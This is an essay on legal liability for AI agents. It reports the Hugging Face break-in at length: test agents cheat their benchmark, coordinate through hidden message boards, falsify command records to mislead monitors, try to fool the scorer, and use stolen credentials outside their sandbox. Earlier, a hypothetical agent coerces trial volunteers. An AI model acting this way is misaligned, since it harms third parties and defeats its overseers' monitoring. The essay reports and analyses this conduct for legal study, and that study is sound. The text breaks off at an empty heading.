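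English courts have been much less willing to impose strict liability for dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine, and the mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless. Later judges confined the rule to dangerous things that escape from the defendant's land and damage someone else's. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an inspector hurt by an explosion inside a munitions factory could not rely on the rule, because nothing had escaped. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) observes that English courts tend to handle such cases through negligence, and to demand so much care that liability becomes almost inevitable.

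Most American states have a broader rule for abnormally dangerous activities. It covers uncommon activities that are known to put others in serious physical danger no matter how much care anyone takes. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. If flying rubble hits a passer-by, the blaster is liable even if he was careful.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes treating the development of advanced AI in the same way. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* begins with a limit on negligence claims. If an SUV driver runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on others. A court would likewise ask whether a developer had run the usual tests before releasing a model, but probably not whether it should have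 released the model at all.

The usual tests and training may fail to find or remove unintended goals. A developer that must pay for any harm its systems cause therefore has a reason to delay a release until it has better tools. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil said the key advantage of liability is that neither the developer nor the government needs to know in advance which steps would make a system safe.

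The existing American rule does not fit AI agents neatly. It covers only physical harm, so it would not cover the computing bill. It also excludes activities in common use, such as ordinary driving, and more than a billion people now use AI. Weil would answer that the dangerous activity is training and deploying the most advanced systems, which very few companies do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly focuses on systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, and would make each person or company that trains or operates one liable for all of the harm it does. Neither version would cover the van, which can only drive.

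Another weakness of strict liability is that no company can pay for a large enough disaster. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths. If a disaster would already bankrupt the developer, one ten times worse would cost it nothing more.

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them. But the developer could not have been confident that a system that would do this would cause such limited harm, so Weil would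 also make it pay for the risk of a much worse outcome.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each claimant's share:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the harm the developer could never pay for, multiplied by its probability when the developer trained or released the system. C_P is the claimant's own loss, and C_T is the total expected loss from the system that the developer can pay for. The E terms measure how much precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the risk of the larger one. If precautions that halve the claimant's expected loss also halve the risk of disaster, E_P is 1. If they cut that risk by only a tenth, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average across all claims.

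Suppose a new statute made the developer in the computing-bill case strictly liable for financial losses, and its agent cost fifty companies £400,000 each. Suppose also that releasing the agent created a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, and that the court valued each life at £10 million. The disaster would cost £10 trillion, and multiplying that by its probability gives an N of £10 million. If all fifty losses are equally closely tied to the risk of disaster, each company receives a fiftieth of N, or £200,000, in addition to the £400,000 it lost.

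Now suppose the developer trains the agent to avoid using passwords when the owner is likely to notice. Half the claims disappear, but the risk of disaster stays the same. The developer saves £10 million in compensation but still owes £10 million in punitive damages, which it can reduce only by reducing that risk. The remaining twenty-five companies share the punitive damages, receiving £400,000 each.

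### Objections to the proposal

The calculation depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure. The table keeps the same fifty claims and changes only that chance.

| Chance of the disaster | N | Punitive damages for each company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | £1 million | £20,000 |
| 1 in a million | £10 million | £200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £1 billion | £20 million |

Experts could defend any of these rows in good faith. Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and that their errors matter little as long as they are not consistently too high or too low. Tests of what a model can do, and how often it behaves dangerously, might also set a minimum for N. I find this only partly convincing. Juries valuing a broken leg may differ by a factor of five, but here the highest award is a thousand times the lowest. A range that wide would give a developer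 little help in deciding how much to spend on safety.

Existing law on punitive damages is another obstacle. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that American courts require malice or recklessness, and that no precedent bases such damages on harm that never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the bottom row of the table is fifty times. Weil thinks legislation is more likely than the courts to bring about the change. England would need legislation too, because its courts award punitive damages only for oppressive conduct by officials, for wrongs calculated to make a profit, or where a statute authorises them.

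The most serious objection is that too few small harms may precede each large one. Weil calls the small ones warning shots and accepts that the scheme depends on them. If there are 1,000 for every disaster, punitive damages can cover disasters up to 1,000 times the insurable limit. With a limit of $10 billion, that is $10 trillion, enough for the million deaths in the example. If there are only ten, punitive damages can cover $100 billion, or about 10,000 deaths. A system that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do something catastrophic might give no warning. For such cases, Weil suggests falling back on a regulator that approves systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

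Developers also have a reason to get rid of the warning shots. In the computing-bill example, hiding half the password use saved the developer nothing in punitive damages, but hiding all of it would have saved the full £10 million, because nobody would have sued. Weil acknowledges this danger and would give most weight to harms whose prevention also makes disaster less likely, but that only changes the size of an award once someone has brought a claim. The worry is realistic because training can hide bad behaviour without removing it. In the small training run that Google reported alongside Gemini 4 Argon, the model whose written reasoning Google had accidentally penalised mentioned shortcuts less often but did not take fewer.

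Others would accept strict liability but limit it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the law on nuclear power, under which the plant's operator alone is liable, without proof of fault, up to a fixed sum. If the same rule applied to catastrophes involving the most advanced models, victims would know whom to sue and the risk would be easier to insure. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims, but not for deterring developers from causing a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that where no private insurer could cover a risk, the government, which would have to deal with the disaster anyway, could charge developers premiums according to the risk and spend the money on safety. It would still have to estimate the probability, but it could do so before anyone was hurt, and developers could not avoid paying by suppressing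 the warning shots.

### Making the AI itself answerable

A more radical option is to let the injured party sue the AI. The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, considers this but proposes no reforms. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties, which can differ from one entity to another. Companies have it, and so do some temples in India and a river in New Zealand. A legislature could allow an AI system to own money and be sued without giving it any of the other rights people have.

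According to the paper, legal personality could fill liability gaps, encourage innovation by separating developers from the liability, and even encourage AI systems to behave safely to avoid being sued. The paper also discusses which systems should qualify, since a spam filter plainly should not, and expresses doubt that any existing system is advanced enough. Courts would still need a standard for judging the AI's conduct.

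They would also need to know what they were judging. A person has one body, but an agent may consist of seventeen copies of a model that work with copies of another company's model and delete themselves when they finish. Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identification, which connects each act to a human who can answer for it, from thick identification. The latter sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever caused the harm.

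They think holding humans responsible will not be enough, for the same reason that the law punishes a shop worker who commits murder as well as, or instead of, the shop. The employer often cannot know what the worker is planning, whereas the worker can prevent the murder by not committing it. Likewise, the humans behind an AI agent may have trained and instructed it carefully without knowing what goal it learned.

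Arbel and colleagues propose as the unit an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, owned by humans but run by AI systems. It can hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. The owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other systems, and nothing counts as the A-corp's act without the certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect incentives to set each A-corp's boundaries. Nearly any goal requires resources, and a manager that shared control with systems pursuing other goals would risk losing those resources. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The seventeen copies would therefore count as one unit if they worked under one certificate and drew on the same assets.

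The computing-bill case shows two problems with this. The agent ran its jobs with someone else's password, which did not require the A-corp's certificate, and an agent that breaks the rules is the least likely to use its certificate. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would be insufficient, and the law could require computing companies to refuse uncertified agents, but an agent using a stolen login may look like an ordinary human customer.

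The other problem is deterrence. A penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if it interferes with the agent's goal. An agent that pursues a low computing invoice might not respond to a £400,000 judgment, because the judgment would not appear on the invoice. Its A-corp might go bankrupt and disappear, as Arbel and colleagues predict, but only after the damage was done. Their argument works better for agents whose goals extend far enough into the future for lost money to matter.

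### Whether this would shield developers

Critics of legal personality worry that it would mainly protect the people who profit from AI. After the European Parliament raised the idea of a new legal status for robots in February 2017, a group of experts called it inappropriate in an open letter. In the computing-bill case, if the agent's A-corp owned £50,000 of computing credit and its owners had limited liability, the company that lost £400,000 would recover at most £50,000. The developer could run a thousand agents through separate A-corps and never risk more than £50,000 on any of them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) takes a similar view of criminal law, finding it impractical to hold AI agents responsible and preferring to hold users and developers responsible instead.

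Supporters can answer that limited liability is a privilege to which the law can attach conditions. The law could require each A-corp to hold a minimum sum or insurance in proportion to the damage it could do. With £1 million of cover, the company would recover everything. But whoever sets the minimum has to estimate the possible damage, and an unintended goal makes that hard to predict.

It would be better to keep the humans liable as well. Employees are personally liable for their own wrongs even when their employer is liable too, and an A-corp's liability could likewise add to that of the humans behind it. Arbel and colleagues would allow claims against the owners when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. English courts already allow something similar for ordinary companies. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue a British parent company over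 pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine, because the parent had arguably taken responsibility for how the subsidiary operated. A developer that controls an agent's training and updates would find it hard to argue that it had less influence over the agent than the parent had over its subsidiary.

If the humans remain liable, though, the A-corp fills the gap that made legal personality attractive only where nobody behind the agent was careless. In those cases it mainly provides a register showing whose agent acted and a fund that can pay the victim. Both would help the company that lost £400,000, but an ordinary company with a licence and insurance could provide them without anyone having to decide whether the agent was a person.

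## The case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Like the agent in the computing-bill case, they used other people's passwords to pursue something nobody had asked for. But they were not working for a customer, and OpenAI had never sold the model behind most of them. This weakens any claim that depends on a finished product, so the case against OpenAI rests mainly on how its staff ran the test and what the company told the public about its safeguards.

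### How the break-in happened

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI models can hack. In each task, an agent must use a particular security flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company ran the tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment intended to keep the agents off the internet. It also switched off the filters that stop its public products from hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

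Some tasks appear to have been impossible, because the flaw gave no access to the flag. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another came from these 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises, explains that agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat.

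OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave messages in an internal service that supplied software to the agents. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent the next few days trying to fool that check.

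On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. By the next day, agents were inside the company's servers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, took further credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's network.

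### What the agents were pursuing

OpenAI's report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been little use to them.

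On either account, the agents had the unintended goal of getting a passing score by any available means. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw. When one way of cheating seemed insufficient, they tried another, as a system with a goal would. OpenAI also found a likely source of this goal in training, where models had sometimes received a reward after breaking into parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch. In one of the runs that produced the main model, this behaviour became more common as training went on.

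However, some agents ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others, so each agent's own score was not the only goal. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, which might explain this, but METR's agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose.

A court would need to treat this evidence with some care. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR noted where it thought an omission mattered. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records, because the agents had found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. METR saw only small and obvious tests of this technique. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts.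 METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

METR could not run the main model, so it could not change one incentive and see whether the agents still attacked. But OpenAI moved the model to restricted storage instead of deleting it, so an expert in a lawsuit might still be able to run that test.

### The warnings before the attack

Most of the evidence that OpenAI should have acted sooner comes from its own report. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

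The agents' activity then crashed the internal software service on 4 July. On 5 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service, and they took it offline. They removed a shared password, blocked the route they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board and began getting out through a different, previously unknown flaw.

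According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not realise how significant the first message board was. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

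Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those incidents may have been much less serious than the July attack, but the complaint describes others that sound serious, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held health information. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and heavily edited messages.

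The state wants the court to end the alleged nuisance, restrict OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

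A defendant in a California civil case usually has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so OpenAI's answer was not yet due in early December 2026. No court appears to have ruled on any of the allegations.

### The possible claims and charges

California and American federal law offer several other ways to hold OpenAI responsible. The table gives the fact that probably matters most to each.

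| Route | Who could use it | What they must prove | Most important fact | What they could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Hugging Face, or people whose data the agents took | A product on the market was defective and caused a loss the law covers | OpenAI never sold the main model | Compensation |
| Negligence | The same | OpenAI owed them a duty of care and carelessly caused their loss | OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering the takeover of its software service | Compensation, and rarely punitive damages |
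| Vicarious liability for the agents | The same | The law treats an agent as an employee, and the attack was part of its job | An agent is not a legal person | Compensation |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The same | The activity is uncommon and stays highly dangerous despite reasonable care, and caused physical harm | The known harm is to data and computer systems | Compensation |
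| Public nuisance | The Attorney General, or a victim with a special kind of harm | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | The alleged 80 or more losses of control | An order to end the danger, or compensation for the victim |
| Unfair competition | The Attorney General | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | What OpenAI told the public about its safeguards | Penalties, court orders and possibly profits |
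| Computer crime | Prosecutors, or a victim in a civil claim | Someone deliberately gained access without permission | No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack | Punishment, or compensation in the civil claim |

### Carelessness in containing and watching the agents

Negligence fits the facts of the break-in better than any other claim for compensation. Hugging Face could argue that, after discovering that its agents' test environment was compromised, a reasonable company would have kept the tests paused until it understood what the agents had been doing. Hugging Face would not have to explain how the agents learned to cheat. Causation would also be unusually simple under this argument, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face began running only after the restart.

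A claim about poor monitoring is a little harder to prove. The main message board appeared late on 8 July, more than two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Someone who noticed the thousands of messages in between could have stopped the test. Hugging Face would have to show that reasonable monitoring would have found the messages and that staff would then have acted. The decision on 27 June to let an earlier test continue makes it less certain that staff would have acted, but it is also evidence of carelessness.

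OpenAI's best defence is that it repaired the weakness it had found, and that the agents escaped through another that even the software's maker did not know about. A court would have to decide whether the repair was a reasonable response to one software fault or an inadequate response to agents that were looking for faults.

OpenAI could also argue that nobody could have expected an attack like this. Its report calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation, and one of METR's investigators titled a piece in Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and a break-in is an obvious risk of testing hacking agents. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, said in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that models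 cheating their way through computer infrastructure had been a focus of the job. California's ban on blaming the AI would also prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence.

Pusateri's point about other labs could support a defence based on normal industry practice. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or use prompts to restrain them. Following normal practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

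OpenAI's experiments suggest that it had such a precaution available. After the attack, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI might reply that it was trying to measure the models' maximum ability. That is a good reason to switch off filters that block all hacking, but a weaker reason to leave out instructions to hack only the assigned target.

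California's rules of evidence stop claimants from using precautions that a company adopts after an accident to prove that it was careless beforehand, so Hugging Face could not use the stronger sandboxes OpenAI has since introduced as proof of carelessness. It would need to focus on what OpenAI knew and could have done by 7 July.

Hugging Face's main difficulty would be the rule against recovering pure economic loss, as in the computing-bill case. Its losses are probably mostly the cost of investigating the attack, replacing credentials and securing its systems. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its systems, but a court might not agree.

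Hugging Face may also have a claim under contract, because OpenAI was one of its customers. If their contract forbids unauthorised access, as such contracts usually do, it could claim its financial losses without proving carelessness. OpenAI would probably answer that the agents were not using its account, and the contract might limit what either side can recover.

Other people's mistakes also contributed to the break-in. Hugging Face's users had left credentials where the agents could find them, and the agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. A court would reduce Hugging Face's award if it found that the company had been careless about security. Punitive damages are less likely, since California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Against a company, it generally also requires the involvement of an officer, director or senior manager.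 If OpenAI is right that its leaders did not understand the warnings, that would help it avoid punitive damages.

### Products, employees and dangerous activities

Strict product liability normally applies to products that a company has put on the market. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, but in a version without the usual safeguards. If a carmaker's prototype escapes from a test track and hits someone, the victim's natural complaint is about how the company ran the track. Hugging Face's natural complaint is likewise about how OpenAI ran the agents. The economic-loss rule would also be an obstacle to a product claim.

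OpenAI would be vicariously liable for its human staff, including anyone who carelessly advised letting a test continue, but not for the agents.

If a legislature treated agents as employees, the disagreement about their motive would matter. An agent that stole the answers to its assigned tasks would resemble the London bus driver, who did his job by forbidden means. One learning to deceive its employer would look more like Skelton, the vengeful auditor. METR's account would therefore help OpenAI more than OpenAI's own account does. But a court that asked about characteristic risks, as in *Bushey*, could hold the company liable on either account.

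A claim for a dangerous activity is stronger here than in the computing-bill case, because very few companies test highly capable hacking agents without safeguards, which makes the activity uncommon. But nobody appears to have suffered physical harm. OpenAI could also argue that a properly isolated sandbox would have made the test safe. That argument would be awkward if OpenAI were also defending a negligence claim, because Hugging Face would ask why OpenAI had not used one.

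Under Weil's proposal, punitive damages would depend on how likely the test had been to end in disaster. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, so a court would have little evidence for setting the amount.

### Public nuisance and unfair competition

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a river or road. Under California law, it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state can act before anyone suffers a particular loss and can ask the court to order the defendant to remove the danger. Nuisance law is therefore useful against a practice that has caused limited damage so far but could cause much more.

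State lawyers have brought nuisance claims over products with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous to children. The companies later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court ruled against the state in 2021, overturning a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it did not think nuisance law covered the sale of lawful products.

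OpenAI's tests are closer to a traditional nuisance than either of these. The company ran them on its own premises, and the effects reached other people, as a factory's smoke does. OpenAI's strongest reply is that the July attack affected a few organisations rather than the public, but Bonta argues that almost any internet-connected computer could be a target. OpenAI could also say that the danger has passed, because it has shut down the model and changed its test environment. The alleged 80 losses of control would then matter a great deal, because a repeated problem is harder for the company to dismiss as an accident it has already fixed.

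Hugging Face could bring its own nuisance claim only if its harm was different in kind from the public's. It probably could show this, because the agents entered its systems, while most people faced only a risk.

The unfair competition claim may be easier for the state to prove. Bonta must show that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular person relied on them. It will be important to compare OpenAI's exact words with what its staff knew when it published them. A claim that the company constantly monitored its tests would be much easier to check than a general statement that it takes safety seriously, which would be hard to prove false.

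The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and none of the money would compensate Hugging Face. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents, the penalties would be at most $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million people who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.

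Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI, which concerns ChatGPT, includes claims of negligence and strict liability and seeks damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California's narrower claims avoid the questions of whether an experimental model is a product and whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care.

### Computer crime without a guilty mind

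Prosecutors would have a strong case against a person who broke into Hugging Face this way. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, people would likely call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and expect an indictment or sanctions.

The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it anyway. The same reasoning, written by a human employee, would be excellent evidence of a guilty mind. But the agents are not people whom a court can convict, and their reasoning does not prove what anyone at OpenAI intended.

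OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack, but only certain targets inside the sandbox. A court can convict someone who commits a crime through an innocent helper, such as an adult who sends a small child to steal from a shop, but the adult must intend the theft. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The statute makes it an offence to cause damage recklessly, but only for someone who first gained access intentionally. A prosecutor who argued that OpenAI was reckless, because its staff knew that agents had already escaped the limits of earlier tests, would still have to prove intentional access. Combining what different employees knew would not help much. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeal court allowed jurors to add together employees' knowledge to decide what a bank knew about its duty to report large cash transactions.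 Courts have been far more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to establish an intention that no single employee had.

The same problem affects Hugging Face's civil claim. The Act lets victims sue for compensation, including for some purely financial losses, but they must show a breach of the Act, which requires that someone intended the access. A prosecution would be no easier under England's Computer Misuse Act 1990, because its basic offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised.

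This result is defensible for the staff who ran the test, because imprisoning people for an attack they did not want or expect would be harsh, even if they were careless. The result is harder to defend for the company, which could run the same test again knowing much more about the risk and still not intend the next break-in. At some point prosecutors could argue that OpenAI knew an attack was practically certain, which the law often treats as intending it. More than 80 losses of control would strengthen that argument, but they would not make an attack on any particular victim certain.

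### Why OpenAI may not have had to report the attack

California's 15-day reporting rule for the most advanced AI models applies only to "critical safety incidents". According to KQED, these are incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. On that reading, the company could have kept the attack from the state if Hugging Face had not noticed it.

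The exclusion may be narrower than this suggests. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, with an exception for evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the state could argue that the exception does not apply. OpenAI would answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its staff, and that their behaviour did not show the required increase in risk. Neither side has a clearly winning argument.

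However it is read, the definition is poorly suited to detecting unintended goals. Regulators would want to know about an agent that breaks into another company, even if it hurts nobody, before a more capable agent does the same. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed such escapes, though others may have had them too. The state learned of OpenAI's alleged 80 incidents through an investigation rather than through its reporting law.

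### What the state attorneys general demanded

On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve eleven categories of evidence, including any notes agents had left with instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop this type of hacking evaluation until it could show how to run one safely.

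The letter relied on press reports, and its statement that the agents were trying to steal an answer key differs from what METR later found. The letter did not legally require OpenAI to stop its tests, because it was not a court order. Its demand to preserve evidence had more force, because a court can penalise a company that expects a lawsuit and destroys relevant material. The attorneys general thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, but they did not identify a specific law against testing an AI agent in an insecure environment.

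Some states then issued subpoenas. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced one on 24 August, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced another at the end of September. Subpoenas can compel disclosure of material that METR could see only with OpenAI's consent, but California's complaint about the company's replies suggests that they do not guarantee quick answers.

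### The European exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the Union as a whole. But the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption puts tests like OpenAI's outside the European Commission's authority.

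OpenAI has a good argument that the exemption covers the main model, because it used the model only for internal research and never planned to release it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as running a trial outside the laboratory to gather data. The agents did reach the real internet, but nobody meant to run such a trial on Hugging Face.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was already on the market, so testing it was not pre-release research, even if OpenAI had removed its safeguards for the test. The Act also expressly requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development, a duty that would make little sense if all development activity were exempt. OpenAI could reply that this duty applies only to models it eventually sells, and that Sol powered only about one in twenty of the agents.

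OpenAI could also object to a fine for what happened in July on grounds of timing. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission gained its power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, three weeks after Hugging Face cut off the agents. The Commission would be less open to this objection if it asked how OpenAI has tested and contained its marketed models since then.

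## Writing a law on responsible entities for general AI agents

No British or American statute designates a company in advance as responsible for what a general AI agent does, so California has had to use consumer and nuisance law against OpenAI. Parliament could fill this gap by adapting the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which makes a named company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The drafter would have to decide who is responsible, what the agent may do, what standard it must meet, who monitors it, who may suspend it and what money is available to pay for harm.

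### Naming the company

A general AI agent may combine one company's model with another company's software and be put to work by a third, whereas a van has one driving system that one company can take responsibility for. The best candidate for an agent's responsible entity is usually the company that supplies the finished product, because it chose the model, the tools and the default permissions, and can normally update every customer's copy. It would be liable to the victim first and then recover what it could from the other companies. A firm that built its own agent from someone else's model would count as the supplier.

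The drawback of naming the supplier is that it may be a start-up with little money. It would also have to pay for harm caused by customers who deliberately misuse its agent, at least until it recovered the money from them. Naming the model's developer instead would usually give the victim a richer defendant, but the developer may know nothing about the tools that another company attached to its model.

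The Act also requires arrangements to ensure the regulator always has a postal and an electronic address for each authorised self-driving entity. This minor provision would matter more for AI agents, because many of their suppliers are abroad.

A register helps only if the victim can tell whose agent acted. Arbel and colleagues compare identifying who is behind an agent to the "Know Your Customer" rules, which require banks to link transactions to identifiable people. Parliament could require agents to give a registration number when they open an account or log in. An agent using a stolen password would probably not give one, so investigators would still need network records, and some victims would never find the supplier.

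### Deciding what the agent may do

The regulator can authorise a self-driving van for particular streets and conditions, but a general agent's uses have no similar boundary. It might read invoices and negotiate with a supplier on the same day.

The drafter could instead list what the agent may do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. In the computing-bill case, the agent might be allowed to read the firm's invoices, draw conclusions about its spending, use its cloud provider's control panel, and start jobs on accounts that the firm has listed. The other company's machines would not be on that list, however the agent got the password.

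This would make the agent less useful, because a firm may want it to find a cheaper provider that nobody had thought of. The list can also easily be too broad. A web browser is a single tool, but an agent with one can shop, send messages and log in to other people's computers.

Too many people use AI for a regulator to approve every use in advance. A workable law would require registration for agents that can act on other people's systems, and prior authorisation only for those with riskier abilities, such as moving large sums or running hacking tools. Some harmful agents would inevitably fall below the threshold for authorisation, and the regulator would have to keep adjusting it as agents improved.

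### Replacing the traffic code

The Act could define a traffic infraction using existing driving offences, with the assumption that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's mental state. Copying this assumption for agents would be a serious mistake, because an agent could then never commit an infraction based on fraud by false representation or the basic hacking offence. The fraud offence requires dishonesty and knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, and the hacking offence requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

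One answer is to define the most important infractions by what the agent did, such as using a password without permission from someone entitled to give it. The supplier would then sometimes be liable when a human employee would have been innocent, for example if a customer gave the agent a password the customer had no right to share. That is tolerable when the supplier only has to pay compensation, but a penalty should require more than proof that the agent did the act.

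For other infractions, the law could assume that the imaginary person knew whatever the agent had retrieved or written during the task, and intended any result that the agent's behaviour reliably steered towards. This goes further than the presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose, because the developer need not have been able to foresee the result. Proving what the agent steered towards might require expensive reruns of the task. Suppliers would also have a reason to train agents to write less about what they were doing, so the law would need to require full records of the pages and files that each agent opened.

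The standard of a careful and competent person works reasonably well for a single act, but agents act far more often than people. If a careful employee opens the wrong customer's account once in 10,000 tasks, an agent that performs five million tasks a year at the same error rate will do it 500 times. The Act avoids a similar problem by also aiming for safer roads overall. A drafter could likewise limit total infractions, but would first need to know how often people make these mistakes, which nobody has measured for most office work.

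### Watching the agent

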